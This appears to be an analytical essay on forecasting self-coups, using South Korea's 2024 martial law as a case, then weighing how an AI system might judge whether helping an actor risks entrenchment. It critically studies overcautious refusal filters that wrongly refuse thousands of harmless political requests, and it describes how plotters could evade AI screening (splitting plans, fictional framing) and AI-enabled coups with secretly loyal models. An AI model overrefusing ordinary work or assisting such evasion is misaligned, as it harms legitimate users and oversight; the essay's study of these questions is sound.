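| 4 December | Seoul High Court | 23 years for Yoon, down from 30, over drone flights into North Korea | Open to further appeal |

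The District Court found that Yoon committed insurrection by sending the army to stop the Assembly from working, not by issuing the decree itself. It reasoned that if an unlawful declaration alone counted as insurrection, presidents might hesitate to command the army in a real emergency. An observer waiting for a clearly criminal act would therefore have seen none until the soldiers were on their way.

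### What country-level evidence suggested

Almost no one in South Korea or abroad expected martial law, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. Freedom House had rated the country "free" since it democratized in 1987. South Korea had also twice transferred power peacefully to the opposition, a common test of an established democracy.

The main public forecasting series had no current estimate for South Korea, because V-Dem's forecasts, CoupCast's archive and the public Polity scores had all stopped before 2024. An up-to-date coup model would have forecast the wrong kind of event anyway, since the decree was a self-coup.

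Goldsmith's count of self-coups implies a rough base rate of about 1.3% a year for each country, or 0.7% over six months. This average covers countries of every kind, so the true figure for a rich democracy may well be lower.

South Korea's place in the Task Force's regime categories is more debatable. The country chooses its presidents in competitive elections, which rules out both types of autocracy. A coder could have classed it as a full democracy or as a partial democracy with or without factionalism, depending on how they judged its party politics. The president and the Assembly had blocked each other for two years, which supports coding it as factional, and even the District Court acknowledged that the constitution offers no adequate way out of such a deadlock. But the opposition was using lawful votes, and refusing to pass the government's bills is an ordinary part of divided government.

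The choice greatly affects the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gave South Korea a 0.2% annual risk of instability as a full democracy. Under the model's odds ratios, the risk would be 0.5% for a partial democracy without factionalism and 2.7% for one with it. A 2.7% risk would have put South Korea on some watch lists, but that estimate would have relied on the same extrapolation from poorer countries as the warning about the United States.

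Even a model that had flagged South Korea for 2024 would probably have been scored as giving a false alarm. The president sent troops to the legislature, but a decree that collapsed overnight is very unlikely to lower a country's Polity score far enough to count as an adverse regime change.

### Warnings about particular people

The opposition's warnings were much more specific. On 21 August 2024 Kim Min-seok, a senior Democratic Party lawmaker, told his party's leadership that he had "well-founded reasons" to believe the government was drawing up a plan for martial law. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the party based its argument mainly on appointments. Yoon had just nominated Kim Yong-hyun as defence minister, and Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung ran the Defense Counterintelligence Command. Both men had attended Yoon's high school.

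On 1 September Lee Jae-myung repeated the warning to the leader of Yoon's party. Lee added that the government might be planning to arrest opposition lawmakers, because a majority of the Assembly could otherwise vote to end martial law.

The presidential office dismissed Lee's remarks as a "false political offensive" the day he made them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office Calls Opposition's Martial Law Preparation Allegations "Unreasonable False Political Offensive"*. At his confirmation hearing on 2 September, Kim Yong-hyun called talk of martial law out of date and asked, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?" The Korea Times' *Defense minister faces treason charges for proposing declaration of martial law* (2024) quoted him again three months later. Much of the press sided with the government at the time. Journalists called the claims unsupported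 in *Democratic Party fans claims Yoon is planning martial rule* (2024), and a columnist ridiculed them in *Wild, wild rumors on declaring martial law*.

Kim Min-seok went further on 25 October, after text messages became public in which a ruling-party lawmaker urged Yoon's national security director to attack North Korean forces. Kim said the government was preparing "to create a war situation and link it to martial law", according to The Asia Business Daily's article *Kim Min-seok*. Ruling-party lawmakers called the messages private.

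The strength of each sign as evidence depended on how much more likely it was if Yoon was planning a self-coup than if he was not. The denials were almost useless as evidence, because the government would have issued them either way. The school ties were weak evidence, because presidents often give sensitive posts to people they trust, and most who do so never attempt a self-coup. The warnings came from politicians who stood to gain by making Yoon look dangerous and who had not made their sources public.

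If the appointments and warnings were ten times as likely under a president planning a self-coup as under one who was not, they would have raised the six-month risk from 0.7% to about 6%. The factor of ten is a guess, and someone who knew the people involved might have defended a higher one. Even so, an observer who took the warnings seriously could still reasonably have expected nothing to happen. A 6% risk would have justified lawmakers planning how to reach the chamber at night and officers asking which orders they could lawfully refuse, but it would not have justified treating the defence minister as a conspirator.

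Lee's point about arrests deserved more weight than it got, because anyone could check it against the constitution. A president without a majority could keep martial law in force only by stopping the Assembly from voting to lift it. Lee concluded that a president who declared martial law would therefore go after the lawmakers, which is what happened, though many people may have concluded that no president would declare it at all.

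Kim Min-seok's later record is a reason for caution about him as a source. Two days after the decree, he said he was "100 percent certain" that Yoon would declare martial law again, according to The Korea Times' *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration* (2024), but Yoon did not. Anyone who trusted Kim completely because of his August warning would have been wrong within two weeks.

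### What came out afterwards

| Date (2024) | Public at the time | Known only later |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | Kim Min-seok's warning; the school ties | Whether a plan existed yet is still unclear |
| 1–2 September | Lee's warning about arrests; the denials | Kim Yong-hyun went on to recommend martial law and order out the troops |
| October | The text messages; Kim Min-seok's second warning | Yoon approved drone flights into North Korea to create conditions for martial law |
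| 3 December | The broadcast; soldiers at the Assembly | The order to arrest 14 politicians |

The drone flights are the most important preparation for martial law that courts have established. Prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones to Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). The Seoul High Court found in December 2026 that he had approved the operation to create conditions for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). Despite this finding, it cut his sentence because it read the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the lower court had. Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to North Korea's launches of rubbish-carrying balloons.

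Given this finding, Kim Min-seok's October warning looks very accurate, because it identified the right mechanism, a provoked crisis with the North. But the evidence he cited was a lawmaker's text messages, and the public account of them does not mention the drones. He may have had other information, or he may have reasoned well from weak evidence and been lucky.

Kim's August warning is harder to judge. Prosecutors argued that Yoon had prepared for about a year, which would mean he started well before the warning. The District Court rejected this in February 2026 because it found the measures "too crude" for such long preparation and saw no specific evidence of it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial*. The two rulings are compatible, since a president could approve a provocation in October without having planned anything the previous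 December. But they leave open the possibility that Kim correctly predicted martial law before anyone had planned it.

Courts have had trouble establishing what people intended, even with sworn testimony and the power to seize documents. The deciding question in the perjury case was whether Yoon already intended to hold a cabinet meeting when his prime minister suggested one. Prosecutors said he did not, and they lost in every court, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026).

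Before the declaration, Prime Minister Han suggested the meeting and helped to summon ministers, which prosecutors saw as giving the decree an appearance of legality. The Supreme Court did not hold him guilty for that, but it held that he joined the insurrection afterwards, when he pressed ministers to sign the decree and discussed blockading the Assembly and cutting off power and water to some media outlets, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026). Calling ministers together could have slowed Yoon down or helped him, and an adviser watching Han would have had little basis for telling which.

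### Why the attempt failed

Unlike the officers who tried to overthrow Turkey's president in 2016, Yoon already controlled the government. He still had to keep the Assembly from voting, but his forces' blockade was far from complete, and enough members got in to hold the vote. Financial News' *I Jumped the Wall, but I Was One Second Late* (2026) reports that Kim Min-seok climbed the Assembly's wall with help from citizens, found the entrances to the main chamber locked, and got in through the speaker's private door a few seconds too late to vote.

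Yoon had also limited the force his troops could use by banning them from carrying live ammunition, which the District Court counted in his favour at sentencing. Soldiers who are not supposed to shoot cannot easily hold a building against a crowd and dozens of determined lawmakers.

Yoon had few allies outside the chain of command. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of his own party, attacked the decree immediately (Lee 2024, *Yoon's Failed Political Coup and South Korea's Mounting Crisis*). A deputy intelligence chief later disclosed an arrest list that reportedly included Han, and said Yoon had told him to "round them all up". The presidential office denied the arrest order, then withdrew the denial two minutes later (The Asia Business Daily, *Presidential Office Issues Statement Denying Arrest Order for Lawmakers*). Several ministers testified that Yoon had told them of his decision shortly before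 the broadcast without asking their views (Kim Tong-hyung 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The secrecy preserved the surprise but probably also left few officials ready to enforce the decree.

One night is too little evidence to show which of these mattered most. If the forces sent to the National Assembly had carried live ammunition or reached the gates an hour earlier, the vote might not have taken place, and South Korea's courts and parties would then have faced a much harder test.

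Yoon's own explanation is that he never meant to hold on to power. He says he issued the decree to alert the public to the deadlock and was prepared to respect a vote against it. If so, its quick end would be no evidence of how well South Korea resists a real seizure of power. The District Court rejected this account, finding that he had tried to seize the legislature, arrest his opponents and rule unchecked for a "considerable time". The arrest orders are also difficult to explain as a message to the public.

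### Forecasting whether a seizure of power will last

The same evidence can be a good guide to whether a self-coup will last but a poor guide to whether a leader will attempt one. South Korea's long record as a democracy was a good reason to expect an attempt to fail, but not to assume that no president would try. Competitive elections, an opposition majority and courts willing to remove a president did not deter Yoon, but they made it hard for him to succeed.

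One failure is still very weak evidence about how durable such seizures are. Suppose one forecaster had given a self-coup in South Korea a 90% chance of failing and another had given it 50%. Yoon's failure would favour the first forecaster's estimate by only 1.8 to 1. The ratio would exceed 10 to 1 only after four such failures in a row.

Forecasters can also easily date the reversal too early. The decree lasted a night, but Yoon kept the powers of the presidency for another 11 days and the office for four months. In January 2025 he used the presidential security service to stop investigators from detaining him. A forecaster who closed the question on the morning of 4 December would have missed a period in which Yoon still commanded armed men willing to resist the law for him.

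The suddenness of the attempt helped Yoon's opponents. The public knew about the decree the same night, and a single vote in the National Assembly could undo it. Orbán's changes in Hungary came as separate laws over several years, and no one vote would have reversed them. South Korea's quick recovery is therefore little reason to expect that the country would also stop a slower, more legal concentration of power.

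The dispute over the decree has not ended. After the February 2026 verdict, Jang Dong-hyuk, the new leader of Yoon's party, refused to break with him and endorsed his reasons for declaring martial law. The long prison sentences may deter a future president from making a similar attempt, but a president from Jang's party might expect more support from it than Yoon received from Han Dong-hoon.

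## Could an AI system judge whether helping an actor risks entrenchment?

An official planning a decree like Yoon's could now ask an AI system to draft the proclamation, plan the cordon around parliament or list the people to arrest. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents on how their models should respond to requests, and parts of both concern abuses of power. Applying these documents to a hard case requires judging what a particular person will do with the help.

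### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, including being "exceptionally helpful" while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. A law review article, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, quotes a passage on power, which tells Claude to refuse any request, including one from Anthropic, that would help someone gather power "in illegitimate ways". The passage compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to break antitrust law.

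In both comparisons the order is obviously wrong, and the soldier can recognise this without predicting whether the government will survive the protests. Many requests that help someone entrench themselves are harder to recognise. A bill to reorganise an election commission might fix a real problem or prepare the way for a stolen election, and its text may not show which.

Anthropic writes that humanity can get some things about the transition to powerful AI wrong but must "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". By that standard, a gain in power that nobody can undo is much more serious than one that voters can undo at the next election, so a model would have to tell the two apart.

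Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. The company also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

OpenAI's highest-level commitments, the "red-line principles" in its *Model Spec* (2025), rule out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes", but do not mention coups. If two of the Spec's top-level rules conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI published a new version in October 2026 but left the red lines unchanged, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

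The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec says models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, and a client's entrenchment in power could be one of those consequences. But OpenAI also warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains this restraint. If the company trained models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Refusing a ruling party's requests because the party seems likely to turn authoritarian would come close to making that kind of judgment.

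The 2025 Spec also covers reversibility, but mostly for a model's own actions on a computer. It calls for extra care with effects that are "difficult or impossible to reverse", such as sending an email or deleting a file. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the previously fixed rule on controlling side effects. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. Requests from people who hold or want political power are often difficult.

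*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, contains the most detailed proposals about seizures of power. It recommends that AI developers write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several stakeholders. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Most of these measures don't require anyone to forecast what a particular actor will do, because they limit everyone. The rules against misuse are the exception, because someone or something has to apply them to individual requests.

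### Four estimates

Judging whether help risks entrenchment requires four estimates. Will the actor attempt to seize or keep power improperly? If so, will the attempt succeed? If it succeeds, will the result last? And how much does the help change each of these? The first three multiply:

P(entrenchment) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(lasting, given success)

The fourth estimate is the difference between this product with the help and without it. The table gives an invented example.

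| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 5% | 6% |
| Success, given an attempt | 40% | 50% |
| Lasting, given success | 50% | 60% |
| Entrenchment | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Together the three changes nearly double the risk, though each looks small on its own. Errors in the three estimates also multiply. If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the true value behind the 1.0% figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.4%, a range much wider than the 0.8-point effect of the help.

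Only the first estimate has much of a measured record, and most of that record is for countries.

| Estimate | Closest evidence | Measured accuracy for particular actors |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Country forecasts; Bright Line Watch's surveys | Some, from the surveys on US politics |
| Success | About half of coup attempts since 1950 succeeded | None; this is a base rate |
| Lasting | V-Dem's recovery rates | None; these are base rates for countries |
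| Effect of the help | No direct evidence | None |

AI systems' good results on general forecasting questions do not show how well they judge the plans of individual officers or ministers.

Country ratings may also be of little use for predicting whether a gradual power grab will succeed. *Democracy in Trouble*, by Williamson, Akor and Edgell, paired democracies that survived a period of decline with similar ones that broke down. It compared South Korea, where democracy survived a decline that began in 2008, with Hungary, where democracy broke down after a decline that began in 2006. Both countries started at 0.85 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. Their scores were also too close to tell apart on 21 of 23 more detailed indicators, covering elections, the media and civil society.

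The comparison shows that two countries with nearly identical scores can have opposite outcomes, but it does not show that ratings are useless in general, because Williamson and colleagues chose the pairs for their similarity. In a policy brief for V-Dem, Nord and Lindberg (2025) suggest an explanation for the different outcomes. Democracies that survive a decline typically do so because the would-be autocrat makes a critical error, such as mismanaging the economy or getting caught up in high-level corruption, and they cite South Korea as an example. To judge whether helping a South Korean official in 2008 risked entrenchment, an AI system would have had to foresee the error.

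### What recovery rates show about lasting power

V-Dem's records offer the best available base rates for the third estimate. Nord and Lindberg count 99 episodes of autocratization that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, and democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them. Since 1994, it has broken down in 40 of the 49 episodes with a known outcome. Yet 42% of the democracies affected since 1994 recovered after breaking down, which is 54% of those that broke down.

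The 42% seems to exclude episodes still under way at the end of 2023. Of the 64 episodes from 1994, 28 were continuing and 36 had ended. Fifteen recoveries would be 42% of those 36, and 54% of the 28 episodes that ended after a breakdown. The table shows the counts that these percentages imply.

| Outcome by the end of 2023 | Episodes since 1994 |
|---|---|
| Democracy survived | 8 |
| Broke down, then recovered | 15 |
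| Broke down, decline ended without recovery | 13 |
| Broke down, still declining | 13 |
| Still a democracy, still declining | 15 |

(This gives 41 breakdowns, one more than Nord and Lindberg's own count.)

The recovery rate falls from 54% to 37% when measured against all 41 breakdowns. It would rise to 68% if the 13 countries that had broken down and were still declining all eventually recovered. The final rate could therefore be anywhere from 37% to 68%, depending on what happens in those countries after 2023.

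Neither the breakdown rate nor the recovery rate measures irreversibility. The 80% figure covers only episodes in which democracy had already declined substantially. An attempt to seize power that fails overnight may not be counted, so the figure is not the chance that such an attempt will succeed.

The recovery rate describes a country's institutions, while entrenchment concerns a particular person or group. A ruler can lose power to a rival who governs just as harshly, so the first ruler's removal doesn't restore democracy. The rate also captures mainly quick reversals. In most recoveries, the decline stopped and reversed within an average of about five years of its start. If a ruler loses an election after 15 years, the country would count as not having recovered for most of that time, even though the ruler could be removed.

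Help from an AI system could also change the conditions that made past recoveries possible. Nord and Lindberg found that recoveries often involved mass protest, a united opposition working with civil society and the courts, and foreign pressure. Someone who wants help splitting the opposition or identifying protest organisers is trying to remove those conditions. The average recovery rate is therefore least reliable for requests like these, which matter most. But Nord and Lindberg think autocrats now find it much harder to consolidate their rule than in the past, so a model that treated every breakdown as permanent would often be wrong.

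### Why a forecast does not give the effect of help

A predictive model learns which traits go together with an event. Those associations can give the wrong answer about what an action causes, because people choose when to act. For example, if donors offer security training mostly to governments that are already in danger, trained governments could have more coups than untrained ones, even if the training reduces every government's risk by a fifth.

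| Governments | Risk without training | Risk with training | Share of untrained group | Share of trained group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaky | 10% | 8% | 10% | 80% |
| Stable | 1% | 0.8% | 90% | 20% |
| All | 1.9% | 6.6% | | |

Governments that receive training have coups more than three times as often as those that do not, even though the training lowers the risk for each of them. A model given only the bottom row would correctly forecast a higher coup risk for governments that receive training, but anyone who read its forecast as advice would cancel a programme that reduces that risk. Conversely, if donors preferred stable governments, harmful training could look safe.

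Researchers can limit the comparison to shaky governments, as in the first two rows. This works if they have recorded everything that influenced both the donors' choice and the risk, but donors often act on private intelligence that no dataset contains. An AI system deciding whether to help would likewise be responding to details of a conversation that are missing from country datasets.

Nord and Lindberg report that, of attempts to remove an autocratizing leader, those using irregular means are the most likely to end in democratic breakdown. Irregular removal may well cause breakdown, for instance by giving the leader an excuse for a crackdown. But opponents may also turn to irregular means because the courts and elections have already stopped working, and democracy might then have broken down anyway. An AI system that refused to help protesters because of this correlation could be protecting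 a leader who had already blocked lawful removal.

The effect of an AI system's help also depends on what the actor would do without it. A ministry with 50 lawyers can draft an emergency decree by itself, so one refusal may delay it by only an afternoon. A small group with no lawyers might depend on the system much more. Because developers release the same model to everyone, each choice is in effect a policy for all similar requests, and that policy may have a large effect even if each answer has a tiny one. If several companies sell comparable systems, though, a refused actor can go to another. Buying from independent providers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, makes it harder for one company to control a government's systems, but it also makes a refusal by one provider less effective.

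### Ten thousand requests

Suppose an AI system receives 10,000 politically relevant requests, of which 10 serve a power grab. Its filter catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 19% of the others, which was the false-alarm rate of the Task Force's model in its best decade.

| | Serves a power grab | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 8 | 1,898 |
| Answered | 2 | 8,092 |

The filter stops 8 of the 10 harmful requests and wrongly refuses about 1,900 harmless ones. Only one refusal in 238 is correct.

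Refusing every political request from the riskiest fifth of countries would do about as well as this only under the generous assumptions that requests come evenly from all countries and that plotters are concentrated in the ones the model flags. If recall fell to 35%, as the Task Force model's did in the following decade, the policy would stop three or four harmful requests and still refuse about 1,900 harmless ones.

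The invented share of 10 in 10,000 is probably too high for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That is roughly 3.5 violations per 10,000 political conversations. Breaking an election rule is usually far less serious than trying to seize power, so the share of real power grabs must be much smaller. However, these figures come from Anthropic's consumer app. A ministry or army might use other products, and the base rate among its requests could be very different.

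Overcoming odds this low takes much better evidence. Before any other evidence, the odds that a request serves a power grab are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A flag from the filter multiplies them by 0.80/0.19, or about 4.2, which gives 1 to 237. If signs as strong as those in South Korea before the decree deserve a factor of ten, they would raise the original odds only to about 1 to 100. If a plotter were 1,000 times more likely than anyone else to make a particular request, that request would raise the original odds to 1,000 to 999, or about even.

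Such a request might be for a plan to keep lawmakers out of parliament so that they can't vote to end emergency rule. Suppose half of the plotters and one in 2,000 other people ask for this. The system would receive five such requests from plotters and about five from others, who might be novelists, historians or the parliament's own security staff. Even then, if it refused them all, about half of the refusals would be mistakes, and it would still help the five plotters who asked for something less obvious.

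Whether an even chance is enough to refuse depends on how much harm each mistake does, which in turn depends on the missing estimate of the effect of help. Suppose a successful power grab does as much harm as a million wrongful refusals. If one answer raises the plot's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, answering a plotter does as much expected harm as 1,000 wrongful refusals. Refusal is then justified for any request with more than about a 1-in-1,000 chance of coming from a plotter, which includes all 1,906 that the filter refused. If the answer raises the chance of success by only 1 in 100,000, the threshold rises to 1 in 11. The flag alone then justifies none of the filter's refusals, but refusing the request about keeping lawmakers out is still justified.

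A supporter and an opponent of the filter could therefore agree on its error rates and on how bad a coup would be, and still disagree because one thinks the system's help matters a hundred times more than the other does. Evidence about the effect of that help would do more to settle their disagreement than a somewhat better forecast of coups.

People whom an AI system wrongly refuses have little recourse. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* objects that Anthropic promises users a well-meaning model but neither protection nor a way to object when the model goes wrong. An appeals process would reduce the harm from wrongful refusals, and so would justify a somewhat lower threshold for refusing. It would not help much in an emergency, when an answer may be worthless a day later.

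### Using country forecasts as background

Country forecasts are most useful when the evidence in the request is already strong. If a request has a 50% chance of serving a power grab in an average country, the chance rises to 83% (odds of 5 to 1) where plotters are five times as common and falls to 17% (1 to 5) where they are a fifth as common. A system that ignored the country would treat both cases as 50%. For an ordinary request, the same information hardly matters, since a chance of 1 in 1,000 rises only to about 1 in 200 in the more dangerous country.

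A forecast can also help check what users write about themselves, because a plotter controls the wording of a request but not the country's coup record. Developers can test a country forecasting model on data from past decades, which they cannot easily do with a language model's judgment of a user's motives.

Instead of refusing a request because of the forecast, the system could send it to a human reviewer. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 1,906 flagged requests in the example would take 318 hours and find eight plotters. Suppose the developer reviewed only requests that involved the security forces, courts or election officials, and only from the riskiest fifth of countries. If such requests made up 3% of requests in every country, there would be about 60 to review, which would take ten hours. A false alarm would then delay the user. However, a store of flagged political conversations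 would be valuable to a government looking for its opponents.

All this depends on having the right multiplier, which a country forecast usually can't supply. Five times the coup risk does not mean five times as many plotters among the people using an AI system. Niger's high coup risk in 2026 came from its army, which was a reason to look more carefully at requests from officers but hardly a reason to suspect organisers from the parties that the junta had dissolved. Most country models don't indicate whom to suspect.

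A blanket rule based on country risk would therefore burden many of the people with the best reasons to ask for help. Journalists, election monitors and opposition lawyers in unstable countries would be refused help that their counterparts in Denmark would get. Refusing everyone isn't neutral either. An AI system that refused every question about martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 would have refused officers planning the blockade of South Korea's Assembly, but also lawmakers asking how many votes they needed to end martial law. Supporters of country forecasts can reasonably reply that the forecast should affect only requests that would strengthen whoever controls armed force. But the system would then have to know who is asking and which side they are on, and it can't learn that from country data.

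Forecasts also give false reassurance about countries that look safe. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* says that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage such a coup, and warns that one could happen even in an established democracy. Several of the leading AI projects are in the United States, which coup models have usually rated as low risk. If an AI system checked requests less carefully in countries with low forecast risk, it could end up checking least carefully where the most capable AI is.

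One solution is to let a forecast raise scrutiny but never lower it. This prevents false reassurance about an American or South Korean official, but it also means the system can't use low forecasts to reduce false alarms in safe countries. The system still needs another way to recognise danger in countries where the forecast doesn't raise scrutiny.

Plotters will also adapt. If they learn that asking how to keep lawmakers out of parliament attracts attention, the share who ask might fall from 50% to 5%. A plotter would then be 100 times as likely as anyone else to make the request, rather than 1,000 times, and the odds that a person making it is a plotter would fall from about even to 1 to 10. The other plotters might divide the plan into harmless-looking parts, claim to be writing a thriller or hide where they are. OpenAI's new Spec addresses some of this. According to Mowshowitz, models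 should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation, unless they have explicit instructions otherwise. That helps when the model itself is acting on computer systems, but not much when it only produces a document that a person will use later.

The difficulty of hiding a plot may help an AI system detect amateurs, but it helps less against a defence ministry. Amateurs who must split a plan among several accounts and check that the parts fit together lose time and may make mistakes. A ministry could present the whole plan as a lawful exercise, with real letterheads and real officers to confirm it.

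### If plotters need fewer people

Coup forecasts rely on data from decades when seizing power required many people's cooperation. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators depend on others today, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. The report concerns AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyberattacks. If such systems could replace soldiers and officials, an attempt that would have failed for lack of support might succeed, and past rates of success and recovery would understate the danger.

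This could be a good reason for AI systems to refuse, as Anthropic's comparison with the soldier suggests. But copies of one model are less independent of each other than soldiers are. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If 100 copies of a model with the same 5% chance of refusing replace them, and all the copies respond alike, the chance that any refuses is only 5%. The difference would be smaller in practice because officers influence one another, but a model that replaced them all would still have to refuse far more reliably than any single officer to provide the same protection.

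Systems from several independent developers would restore some of that variety. A model's tendency to refuse also protects nobody if someone has secretly removed it, which is why Davidson and colleagues want audits for secret loyalties. Anthropic states that Claude should refuse even Anthropic. That covers an open request from the company, but it cannot by itself prevent someone at a developer from training a different model.

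Nobody yet knows how much the past record will mislead forecasters. They might point out that coup models have kept working through other changes in technology, and that soldiers and officials still run every government. The concern is strongest for forecasts over many years, which judging entrenchment requires.

### Judging the act requested

A model could refuse to help with particular acts no matter who asks, rather than trying to estimate the actor's intentions. It might refuse to plan the arrest of lawmakers, forge election results, invent a pretext for emergency rule or build secret loyalty to one person into a government's computer systems. The same rule would apply whether the risk of a coup is high, as in Niger, or low, as in Norway. Developers could test it by giving the model thousands of labelled requests and counting its mistakes, so they wouldn't have to wait years to see whether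 coups occur.

Such a rule also leaves less to the model's discretion. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing Claude with an experienced professional, since society trusts professionals partly because they are liable. A client can sue a lawyer and a regulator can strike one off, but a model that misjudges a minister's intentions faces nothing comparable. A published list of forbidden acts would at least let outsiders see which rule the model had broken.

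In South Korea, a rule like this would have covered the order to arrest 14 politicians and the plan to block the Assembly. It would probably have missed the drone flights of October 2024, because a request to plan one would have looked like ordinary military work unless it mentioned the purpose. It would also have missed the appointment of Yoon's schoolmates. The rule works best near the end of a plot, when the purpose is hard to disguise but little time remains.

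Fixed rules are weakest against gradual entrenchment. Hungary's government changed its media rules, courts and election commission through a series of separate measures, and many governments reform such institutions for good reasons. A rule broad enough to forbid all help with those measures would block ordinary politics, while a narrow one would allow the whole series. Since most recent democratic breakdowns have been gradual, defenders of judgment can fairly argue that somebody has to assess the measures together.

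A middle course is to ask how the requested act would affect other people's ability to reverse it. The AI system would check which body could still undo the act, by what vote, and whether the person asking could prevent that vote. In South Korea, the constitution let a majority of the Assembly end martial law, so a request to stop that majority from meeting was dangerous whatever the president intended. The same questions distinguish a law that raises judges' salaries from one that lets a prime minister dismiss any judge who rules against the government. Answering them doesn't require forecasting a coup, and a lawyer could check the answers.

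The answers are less useful where constitutional checks exist only on paper. Djibouti's lawmakers voted to remove the age limit for presidential candidates. A later parliament could formally reverse that vote, but this offers little protection if the president's allies control parliament. A model would need to know how independent the parliament and courts actually are at that moment. Language models agree least with V-Dem's experts on ratings that have just changed, so someone who knows the country would still need to review requests when its courts or parliament may have recently lost their independence.
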